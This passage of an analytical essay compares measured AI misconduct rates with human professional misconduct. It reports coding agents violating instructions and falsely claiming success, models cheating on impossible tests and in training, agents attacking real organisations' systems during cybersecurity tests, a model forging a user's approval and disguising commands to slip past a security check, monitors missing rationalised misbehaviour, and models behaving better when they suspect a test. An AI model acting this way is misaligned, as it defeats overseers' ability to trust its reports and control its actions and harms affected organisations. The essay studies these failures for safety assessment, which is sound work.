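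Software developers' complaints give a much higher rate. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and AI coding agents from September 2024 to April 2026. They used a language model to find episodes where the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or wanted, and the developer objected. A second pass removed nearly half of these as unsupported by the conversation, leaving 16,118 episodes, or 0.78 per session. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

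In 38% of the episodes the agent violated an explicit constraint, and in 23% it misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. Some episodes involved both. The 38% figure implies about 6,200 violations, or 0.3 per session. An earlier study of one of the two datasets counted about 59 tool calls (actions such as editing a file or running a command) per session. If that average held for both datasets, the rate would be about 0.5 constraint violations per 100 actions, at least 50 times Anthropic's figure for circumvented restrictions.

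The two figures measure different things. Tang and colleagues count an agent that keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it to stop. They attribute 74% of the constraint violations to failures to follow instructions, which in an employee would often look more like incompetence than misconduct. About 90% of all episodes created extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. But the study misses every case that the developer didn't notice or fixed without comment, so it probably undercounts false reports of success, which are most likely to deceive people who don't check. The overall rate fell during the period, but constraint violations and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes.

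### Training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when an attempt, called an episode, meets the test for success. Anthropic used automated classifiers to screen samples of these episodes for cheating and dishonesty, and the system card compares the results for Mythos 5.1 with those for earlier Claude models.

| Behaviour | Mythos 5.1 | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
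| Gave a false account of its own work | 0.18% | 0.16% to 0.59% |
| Cheated on a coding task and was rewarded | About 0.06% | 0.12% to 0.44% |
| Tried to obtain answers from outside the task's materials | About 20% | Up to 28% |
| Sought or used credentials it should not have, in a fixed set of tasks | None flagged | Below 0.01% |
| The same, in all its training tasks | 0.43% | Not directly comparable |

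Attempts to find answers were more than 300 times as common as cheating that earned a reward. Counting only the rewarded cases makes the rate look low, as it would if an employer counted only successful thefts. Anthropic cautions that whether an attempt was wrong often depends on the context, so the 20% probably includes some harmless searching. The 0.18% is too low, because the classifier flags only clear contradictions between what the model did and what it reported.

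Measured rates depend on the mix of tasks as much as on the model. Mythos 5.1 had no flagged cases of credential misuse in the older tasks, but a rate of 0.43% across the full set, which included newer tasks. Anthropic also found that about half the training environments in which models operate a computer's graphical interface rewarded cheating or left room for it, and it withdrew those environments from future training. In new tests of the same kind of work, Mythos 5.1 cheated in around 15% of attempts.

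### Tasks that only cheating can complete

*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) reports the broadest comparison between developers, covering 44 model versions from six families on the same 20 programming tasks. Each task came with a written specification and five automatic tests. Four tests agreed with the specification and the fifth contradicted it, so no honest solution could pass all five. The instructions said the task would be accepted only if every test passed, and that the test file must not be changed. Each version attempted every task under three conditions: without pressure, after being told it had failed three times, and under threat of shutdown.

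Agents cheated in 1,700 of the 2,640 episodes (64.4%). The three conditions made little difference, with rates between 61% and 67%. Differences between versions explained 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and the condition together explained 5%.

| Family (developer) | Average before July 2026 | Average from July 2026 | Newest version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 68% | 0% | 0% |
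| GPT (OpenAI) | 94% | 51% | 0% |
| Gemini (Google) | 86% | 67% | 13% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 70% | 52% | 43% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 85% | 93% | 90% |

Cheating became more concentrated because some new versions almost never cheated while others still did. The Gini coefficient was .15 among the 28 versions released before July 2026 and .48 among the 16 released later. Five of those 16 produced 64% of the group's cheating. Chance explains much less of this concentration than it does in many complaint statistics about people, because every version had 60 opportunities to cheat. No individual version improved; developers replaced old versions with new ones. Ozer and colleagues chose July 2026 as the dividing line after seeing the data, so the sudden change needs confirming with later releases.

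Five versions cheated in every episode, while three Claude versions and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. But a model that never cheated in 60 attempts could have a true rate as high as 5%, 500 times the 0.01% in Anthropic's monitoring. Tests of this size can distinguish a model that cheats often from one that rarely does, but they can't confirm the very low rates that matter when a model carries out millions of tasks.

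It is debatable how much of the 64% resembles misconduct. Agents changed the forbidden test file in only eight episodes. In the other cheating episodes, they wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test, which broke the specification but followed the instruction to pass every test. Ozer and colleagues estimate, after correcting for reports their keyword search missed, that agents told the user about the conflict in roughly half of the cheating episodes. Agents therefore cheated without mentioning the problem in about 32% of all episodes, which is the better figure for assessing deception.

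Ozer and colleagues warn against comparing their 64.4% rate directly with the prevalence of offending among people. They designed the tasks so that passing every test required breaking a written rule, so the rate is weak evidence of how often models misbehave in general. The die-roll and coin-flip experiments on people have the same limitation.

The measured rate can also depend heavily on how auditors look for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a summary of research by the security firm Dreadnode, describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of one benchmark's logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. Those audits covered different sets of attempts, but a ten- to hundredfold difference suggests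 that they also missed a lot of cheating.

When Kouremetis added an explicit prohibition and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, the models' propensity to cheat fell from 33% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. The 8.5% figure is better evidence of deliberate rule-breaking, because looking up an answer is not clearly misconduct unless it is forbidden.

### Incidents and their denominators

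Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were taking tests in which they had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. They had been told that they had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in a fuller assessment that September. The four incidents took place over seven test runs, because one model attacked the same target in four of them.

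Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training episodes and tests unrelated to security, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in the same month, in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

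| Cases | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 8 per billion |
| 3 incidents | 141,000 security-test transcripts with possible internet access | 2 per 100,000 |
| 1 run | 35 AISI runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% |
| 9 runs | 43 AISI runs of Mythos 5 | 21% |

The second rate is about 2,500 times the first, though three of the four incidents appear in both. In nearly all of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no occasion to attack anyone, so including them lowers the rate without showing how models behave when they do have occasion.

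The figure of 141,000 probably overstates the number of real opportunities for misbehaviour, which might be a few thousand or a few hundred. A model that found the hidden data inside the simulated network had no reason to look further, and all four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. Fewer opportunities would mean a proportionally higher rate. Counting runs instead of incidents would also double the rate, since the first three incidents consisted of six runs.

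The 21% rate has a denominator much closer to the number of opportunities for misconduct, but the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to avoid real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine runs in 43. That count would be consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent, because one agent left messages and materials online that later agents found and used. The other five models in AISI's exercise took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs.

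AISI catalogued 19 actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

Recreating a situation many times shows how often a model misbehaves in it, without requiring a guess about how often the situation arises. Anthropic built a simulated test, based on the incident involving Mythos 5, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. So misbehaviour can be very likely in the right circumstances, even if those circumstances are rare. These figures have two weaknesses. Anthropic chose the scenario because Mythos 5 had already misbehaved in it, which will tend to make that model look worse than it would in a scenario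 chosen at random. And the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### What monitors miss

The rates from monitoring and transcript searches are recorded rates, so they leave out undetected cases. AI developers have an advantage over most employers because they can keep a full transcript of the work and search it again with better methods, but these searches can also miss cases. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, including those of the fourth incident. In its later search, a first scan picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for Claude to review, so the count would omit any case that the scan missed or Claude misjudged.

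Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three original incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5. That model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not, which led the monitor to assess that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic considers this incident the most worrying of the three. If monitors tend to miss cases in which a model rationalises its behaviour, their detection rate will be lowest for some of the cases that matter most, and no single multiplier will correct the figures. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours in Anthropic's tests.

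Outsiders have found misbehaviour that developers' own checks missed. While testing Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners found that the model had read files outside its permitted environment in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Both cases were mild, but Fable 5's recorded rate of this behaviour had been zero until the partner knew to look for it.

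Newer models may be harder to monitor. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing a secret side task undetected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence because the tests measure what the model can do when told to rather than what it does unprompted.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real work, just as people steal less when they know somebody is checking. The LessWrong user peralice (2026) tested this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that offered an obvious illicit shortcut. Fable 5.2, released in November, took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1,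 whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

The fivefold fall is about as large as the fall among people in the online dice games when a computer recorded the roll. But it comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The added line might also have reminded the model that the shortcut was unacceptable, in which case the model was following a hint and not hiding anything.

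Fable 5.2 also cheated least on peralice's wider set of tests, at about 10% on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Peralice first took some of the remaining cases for automated grader errors because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded legitimate, but a closer look showed that the descriptions were false. Any audit that relies on a model's account of its own work will therefore tend to undercount cheating.

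Anthropic measures test awareness partly by examining models' internal activity. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, it looked for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that such signs were clear in 43% of transcripts from the automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the same post, cheema complains that the card hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that test awareness may also be more common than it believes.

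The size of the effect determines how far a measured rate needs correcting. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, the model recognises the test in 43% of them, and recognition cuts misbehaviour to a fifth. If *r* is the rate when the model suspects nothing, then:

0.57*r* + 0.43 × *r*/5 = 2%

This gives an *r* of about 3%, so the audit would understate the rate by a third. If the model recognised every test, *r* would be 10%.

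Ozer and colleagues suggest that better recognition of tests could explain some of the decline in cheating among newer models. A fivefold reduction, like the one peralice found, would not explain all of it. It would have brought the rate down from Claude Sonnet 5's 80% of episodes to 16%, but its successor, Opus 5, cheated in only 2%. In their shutdown condition, Ozer and colleagues told agents that they were being evaluated, and the average rate of cheating was 61%, compared with 65% without any such message. But they also threatened to replace agents that failed, which gave the agents a reason to cheat.

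## Turning human records into a per-action baseline for AI

Most records of human misconduct give a rate per person per year, while Anthropic reports its models' misbehaviour per completion. Dividing a yearly rate by the number of actions a person takes in a year puts the two in similar units. For financial advisers, the result can range from less than one to several thousand acts of misconduct per million actions, depending mostly on what counts as an action.

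### The conversion formula

The calculation needs four numbers:

- *r*, the recorded incidents per person per year
- *m*, the acts of misconduct in each incident
- *d*, the share of incidents that end up on record
- *N*, the opportunities each person has in a year

If only a share *d* of incidents reach the record, the true number is *r* ÷ *d*. Each incident contains *m* acts, which makes *r* × *m* ÷ *d* acts per person per year. Dividing by the number of opportunities gives the per-action rate, *q*:

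*q* = *r* × *m* ÷ (*d* × *N*)

The formula assumes that unrecorded incidents contain as many acts as recorded ones. This probably makes *q* too high, because incidents with more acts are more likely to be recorded.

Acts and opportunities also have to be counted in the same unit. Suppose a broker makes 300 needless trades in one client's account to earn commissions. That is 300 acts if *N* is the number of trades, but one if *N* is the number of clients. Setting *m* at 300 and dividing by the number of clients would overstate *q* 300-fold.

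### Financial advisers

In an average year, 0.60% of advisers receive a misconduct disclosure. This slightly undercounts incidents, because Egan and colleagues count an adviser with several disclosures in a year only once. The calculation here assumes that *N* is 10,000 actions a year, or 40 on each of 250 working days, which might include recommendations, trades, forms and messages to clients.

In the simplest case, each incident is a single act and every incident is recorded, so *m* and *d* are both 1:

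0.006 ÷ 10,000 = 6 in 10 million

A more realistic assumption is that each incident involves ten acts and that a third of incidents are on record, which is the detection rate Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud.

0.006 × 10 ÷ (1/3 × 10,000) = 18 in a million

That is one action in about 56,000, a rate 30 times higher. The table starts from this second case and changes one input at a time.

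| Input | Range tried | Acts per million actions | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents (*r*) | 0.12% to 0.6% a year | 3.6 to 18 | 5 |
| Share on record (*d*) | 1/2 to 1/10 | 12 to 60 | 5 |
| Acts per incident (*m*) | 1 to 100 | 1.8 to 180 | 100 |
| Opportunities (*N*) | 100,000 to 50 a year | 1.8 to 3,600 | 2,000 |

The lower value of *r* counts only regulatory actions, arbitration awards and civil suits. For *N*, the number of opportunities, 100,000 would include almost every message and mouse click, while 50 would mean about one real chance a week to profit at a client's expense. *N* affects the result far more than any other input and has the least evidence behind it.

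### Scientists and papers

For scientists, a paper is a natural unit. US institutions or the federal Office of Research Integrity found misconduct in 84 cases in 2025. If the workforce they cover is about 155,000 people, *r* is 0.054% a year. I assume each scientist leads one paper a year.

If each case involves one false paper (*m* = 1) and every case is on record (*d* = 1), about one paper in 1,800 involves misconduct. If each case involves five false papers and only a third of cases are on record, the rate is 0.8%, or one in 120. The second figure is close to the 1% of submissions in which *The Journal of Cell Biology* found manipulated images, though that check would have missed most other kinds of falsification.

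Papers are easy to count, so the choice of *N* matters much less here. Even assuming that a scientist leads five papers a year would lower the result only fivefold. The result depends most on the share of cases detected. If half of all cases are on record, the rate is 0.5%, but if only one in 50 is, as the Dutch survey implies, the rate is 14%. A rate that high is hard to believe when so few of the papers checked had manipulated images.

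The choice of unit determines which profession has the higher rate. Advisers' yearly recorded rate is about 11 times that of scientists. But in the simplest version of each calculation, scientists' rate per opportunity is 900 times that of advisers, because the unit for scientists is a paper, which takes a year, and the unit for advisers is an action, which takes minutes. If *N* for scientists were also 10,000, counting every measurement and every decision to exclude data, their rate would fall to one in 18 million. None of these figures shows which profession is more honest.

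### Beside an AI model's rate

Anthropic's monitoring found that its Fable 5.1 model circumvented restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. That upper bound is about 170 times the lower adviser figure (6 in 10 million) and nearly six times the higher one (18 in a million). But if advisers have only 50 real opportunities for misconduct a year, their rate per opportunity is 36 times the upper bound. Whether the model looks better or worse than advisers therefore depends on a guess about how many opportunities advisers have, and the model's true rate could be well below the upper bound.

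Even with better inputs, the two rates would not be comparable, because they count acts of different severity. Anthropic describes several of the cases behind its figure. In one, Fable 5.1 asked a second AI agent to post a code review, and the agent refused because the request had not come from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another agent with a message in the user's name, falsely saying that the user had written the review. In another, a deletion needed the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. An employee who forged a manager's approval could expect to be dismissed.

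Other cases were much milder. When a malfunctioning security check was blocking all its version-control commands, Fable 5.1 reworded a routine command so the check would not recognise it. Many employers would regard that as a minor breach at most, whereas the median payment to a client in the adviser data was $40,000. Automatic controls also stopped some of the model's attempts, including the message in the user's name, but advisers' records consist mostly of acts that nobody stopped in time. Counting advisers' blocked attempts would raise their rate by an unknown amount.

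The number of completions is also a poor measure of opportunity. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested up to 12 models on 40 workplace scenarios, each in two versions, and scored the severity of any misconduct from 0 to 5, counting 3 or more as a failure. The failure rate was 83% for an education assistant and 79% for a healthcare administrator, but only 4% in a scenario about suppressing a drug maker's quality-control data and zero for a mental-health chatbot. Each rate comes from only 24 runs, but chance can't explain such a wide spread.

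Suppose one completion in 10,000 offered a temptation like the education assistant's, and the rest offered none. A model that failed in 83% of the cases with a temptation would have an overall failure rate of 0.83 in 10,000, which is below Anthropic's ceiling.

Supervision also differs, because most advisers presumably knew how closely anyone was checking their work, while a model may be unsure whether it is in a test. cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for how far a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Without a measure of that, nobody knows whether a model's observed rate corresponds to a supervised or an unsupervised human rate.

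### What a matched comparison would need

A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same work, with the same planted opportunities to break a rule. The call-centre experiment, in which fundraisers could claim donations that nobody had promised, is a reasonable model. Both groups would believe the job was real and have the same information about who checks their work. Graders would not know whether a person or an AI system had done the work. They would count blocked attempts to break a rule for both groups and rate the severity of every act on the same scale.

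The sample could be a manageable size if the planted opportunities were tempting enough. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% misconduct rate from a 0.5% rate, a study would need about 4,700 opportunities in each group, or about 235 people per group with 20 opportunities each. In practice it would need more people, because one person's choices tend to resemble one another.

Matching the temptation itself is harder. Money motivates a fundraiser but may not motivate a language model, while a model trained to pass tests may be drawn to shortcuts that a bored employee would ignore. A comparison based only on opportunities to file false expense claims would probably favor the AI, while one based only on impossible programming tasks might favor the people. A study could include several kinds of temptation and report each separately, but any overall rate would still depend on the mix.

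Matching also needs a common unit of work, because an AI agent may need 100 completions for a task that a person would describe as three or four decisions. Measuring misconduct per finished task avoids this problem. At one circumvention per 10,000 completions, an agent that used 10,000 completions to do a year of an adviser's work would average one circumvention a year, and an agent that used a million would average 100. A human adviser averages 0.018 incidents a year, after allowing for unrecorded ones.

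### How many clean trials are enough

A developer might try to show that a model commits misconduct no more often than people do by running it many times without seeing any. If the model's true rate is *q* per trial, the chance of *n* independent trials with no misconduct is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *q*. A run of *n* clean trials therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 3 ÷ *n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

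| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 18 in a million | 167,000 |
| 6 in 10 million | 5 million |

A single failure would raise the last figure from 5 million trials to 7.9 million. If the graders noticed only a third of failures, even a result with no detected failures would require 15 million trials. A grader that wrongly flagged one innocent trial in 100,000 would also produce about 50 false alarms in 5 million trials, and someone would have to investigate each one.

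Five hundred advisers, each performing 10,000 actions a year, would need a year to perform 5 million. An AI model could do this much faster, but the trials would have to be varied and resemble real work. Running the same 20 tasks 250,000 times each would provide excellent evidence about those tasks but little about any others.

Anthropic generated tens of thousands of targeted test transcripts for its assessment of Mythos 5.1. If 50,000 of them had tested for one kind of misconduct and none had shown it, Anthropic could have ruled out rates above 6 in 100,000, which is 100 times the lower adviser figure. Anthropic accepts that for some rare behaviours "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and considers this an inherent limitation of behavioural testing. Ordinary use produces far more completions than tests do, but the number of opportunities for misconduct is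 unknown.

### Estimates of human reliability

Some estimates of human reliability are much higher. In *Humans are very reliable agents* (June 2022), the LessWrong user alyssavance argued that AI benchmarks measure average performance, while jobs such as driving require near-perfect performance even in the worst case. The US has about one traffic death per 100 million miles, so at 100 decisions per mile, a driver makes a fatal mistake about once in 10 billion decisions.

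Another estimate covers McDonald's employees who shout racial slurs at customers. McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day, or 25 billion a year. The post assumes that one such incident makes the news each year, and that a tenth of all such incidents do. The rate would then be ten in 25 billion, or one in 2.5 billion customers. The conversion is the same as for advisers, with *d* set at 10%.

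A tenth seems far too high a share of restaurant insults to make the news. If one in 10,000 did, the rate would be one insult per 2.5 million customers. The driving estimate has a different problem as evidence about misconduct, because most fatal crashes are accidents. In the comments, alyssavance made the same distinction, comparing intentional murder to AI misalignment rather than to error.

The post's comparison with the AI models of 2022 is out of date, but the replies apply to any estimate of this kind. ArthurB objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most mistakes with their next decision. If there were one critical decision every ten miles, the error rate would be one in 10 million, 1,000 times the original estimate. There is no evidence for choosing 100 decisions per mile over one every ten miles. Deaths per mile can be calculated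 without assuming how often drivers make critical decisions, so they are a better basis for comparing human drivers with self-driving cars.

ArthurB also argued that the standard should be a rested, attentive driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Douglas_Knight replied that the average matters if robots replace all drivers, but that robotaxis will first replace taxi drivers, who are probably sober. If robotaxis are cheap enough, they might also replace some drunk drivers. On this view, the right human baseline is whoever would otherwise have done the work, and that changes as the technology spreads.

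Several commenters attributed human reliability partly to institutions. According to dsj, people make errors all the time, but organisations add safeguards so that one person's error doesn't become a catastrophe. The commenter Unnamed pointed out that surgery used to be much deadlier, so its present safety comes from better tools, procedures and training rather than anything inherent in surgeons. JBlack answered that this may not matter, because if people are reliable only within such a system and an AI can't make use of it, people are still the safer choice.

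A supervised profession's record fairly describes what a client gets from it today, but an AI system put into the same job would not necessarily match that record. The profession's safeguards evolved to catch human mistakes, as dadadarren noted, and an AI's mistakes may be different. Bucky added that jobs people couldn't do reliably would not exist in their present form. The post's examples are therefore selected from tasks that people do well.

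### Whether Claude would keep its job

AI safety researchers have also argued over whether a person who behaved like Claude would keep their job. In one online discussion, a critic compared Claude models to new staff who work 50 times faster than their colleagues and arrive in thousands of copies. The critic estimated that they do their jobs well about 98% of the time but seem to knowingly mislead their managers about 2% of the time, for example by reporting unfinished tasks as complete. They also sometimes find the tests for their work and produce something that passes without solving the problem. The critic thought a human employee would have been fired by now.

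A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that this overestimated ordinary employees, who also mislead their managers but are better at not getting caught. The researcher agreed that AI probably cheats on assignments more often than people do, but was quite unsure, and thought the opposite might be true where corruption is widespread and unpunished. The critic answered that such employees are also a real problem, and one reason non-profits often drift from their original mission. The researcher then questioned what the comparison with a dismissed employee meant, because customers know about these faults and pay for Claude anyway. If it were as slow and expensive as a person, almost nobody would use it.

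Another participant accused the critic of choosing the examples that looked worst for Claude. The participant argued that employees often have goals of their own, such as winning a promotion or spending money to protect a department's budget, while Claude seems to think mostly about the task. The critic also expected such goals to be more common in people than in today's models, but thought the point was wrong, or at least weak, as a claim about the evidence.

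The 2% figure is one person's impression. If it were accurate, an employee who completed 1,000 tasks a year would knowingly mislead a manager about 20 times, which few employers would forgive if they noticed. But dismissal is a poor test of acceptable conduct. Restaurant managers seldom dismissed servers whom software flagged for theft, and about half of financial advisers keep their jobs after a misconduct disclosure. Employers tolerate a good deal from useful staff, so whether Claude would keep its job depends as much on its usefulness as on its honesty.

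### What "human-level" could mean

The phrase "human-level alignment" doesn't specify which humans or under what conditions. The table gives rough numbers for financial advisers, assuming a third of incidents are on record, ten acts per incident and 10,000 opportunities a year.

| Standard | Incidents per 100 advisers a year | Acts per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Average adviser, normally supervised | 1.8 | 18 |
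| Median adviser, normally supervised | 0.6 | 6 |
| Average adviser at a cleaner firm | 0.7 | 7 |
| Average adviser, unsupervised | 2.3 to 9 | 23 to 90 |
| Median adviser, unsupervised | 0.8 to 3 | 8 to 30 |

The median rows assume that the median person's rate is a third of the mean. That ratio comes from malpractice claims against doctors, which are mostly about error, so it may not hold for advisers' misconduct. The unsupervised rows multiply the supervised rates by 1.3 to 5, a guess based on studies of audits and monitoring.

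Nobody can identify the best professional from records, although that person would set the most demanding standard. By the rule of three, even an adviser with 30 years without recorded misconduct could have a true yearly misconduct rate as high as 10%. Groups give better estimates. Egan and colleagues found misconduct records for about one in 36 advisers at USAA Financial Advisors, compared with one in 14 overall. The cleaner-firm row assumes that USAA's yearly rate is lower in the same proportion, although the type of business may explain some of the difference.

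These standards range from 6 to 90 acts per million actions, a 15-fold difference, which is much smaller than the 2,000-fold effect of changing how one counts opportunities. The choice of occupation can also matter more than the choice between mean and median. Egan and colleagues cite a yearly rate of corruption among public employees below 0.01%, less than a sixtieth of the recorded rate for advisers. Different methods of counting probably explain much of that gap, since a settled complaint is far easier to establish than corruption.

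For catastrophic acts, the human standard is much stricter. About one security-clearance holder in 3 million is known to begin spying in a given year. If each had 10,000 opportunities a year, the rate would be one in 30 billion, and showing that an AI matched it would take 90 billion trials without a failure. Developers can't establish human-level trustworthiness for such acts by counting failures in tests, so they would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how a model makes its decisions.

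### Equal rates and unequal risk

An AI system with the same misconduct rate as humans could still be more dangerous. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of committing some serious act in a given year, about ten will do so in an average year. If 1,000 copies of one AI model each have the same 1% chance but all behave identically, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will commit the act that year and a 99% chance that none will.

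| | 1,000 independent people | 1,000 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of offenders | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no offenders | 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance of 100 or more | Practically zero | 1% |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 99 |

An organisation can plan for ten offenders a year by insuring against the losses, investigating the cases and replacing the people. It may not survive a year in which its entire workforce offends at once, and it would have no warning if the previous 99 years had passed without an offence.

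Real copies fall between these extremes. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the same test by the UK AI Security Institute, so copies of a model don't always do the same thing. But they share the same training and may receive the same faulty instruction or software update on the same day. If *n* copies each have a chance *p* of offending, and the correlation between any two is *ρ*, the variance in the number of offenders is:

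*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 3 to 32.

Shared failure also weakens the safeguard of having one person check another. If two people each have a 1% chance of approving a fraudulent payment and decide independently, both will approve it in one case in 10,000. If two copies of a model each have the same 1% chance but their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, both will approve it in about one case in 200. People are not fully independent either, since spies recruit their friends and advisers pick up misconduct from colleagues, but a thousand employees rarely all change their behaviour at once, as copies of a model can.

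When a developer corrects a fault in an AI model, the correction can reach every copy, whereas dismissing one dishonest adviser does nothing about the others. Testing one copy before release also provides evidence about all of them. These advantages help most if the fault appears in testing or in the first small incidents, before it causes serious damage.

Total misconduct also depends on the volume of work. At 18 acts per million actions, 640,000 advisers taking 10,000 actions each would commit about 115,000 acts of misconduct a year. An AI system with the same rate would commit as many doing the same work, and about 346,000 if cheaper advice tripled the amount of work. Some of the extra customers might otherwise have had worse advice, or none, which would offset some of the added harm.

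Speed reduces the time available to catch a problem. An adviser whose firm reviews his work once a month takes about 840 actions between reviews. An AI system that takes one action per second would take 2.6 million in that time, and at the adviser's rate of misconduct per action, it would commit about 47 acts of misconduct before the next review. To limit it to 840 actions between reviews, someone would have to check its work every 14 minutes.
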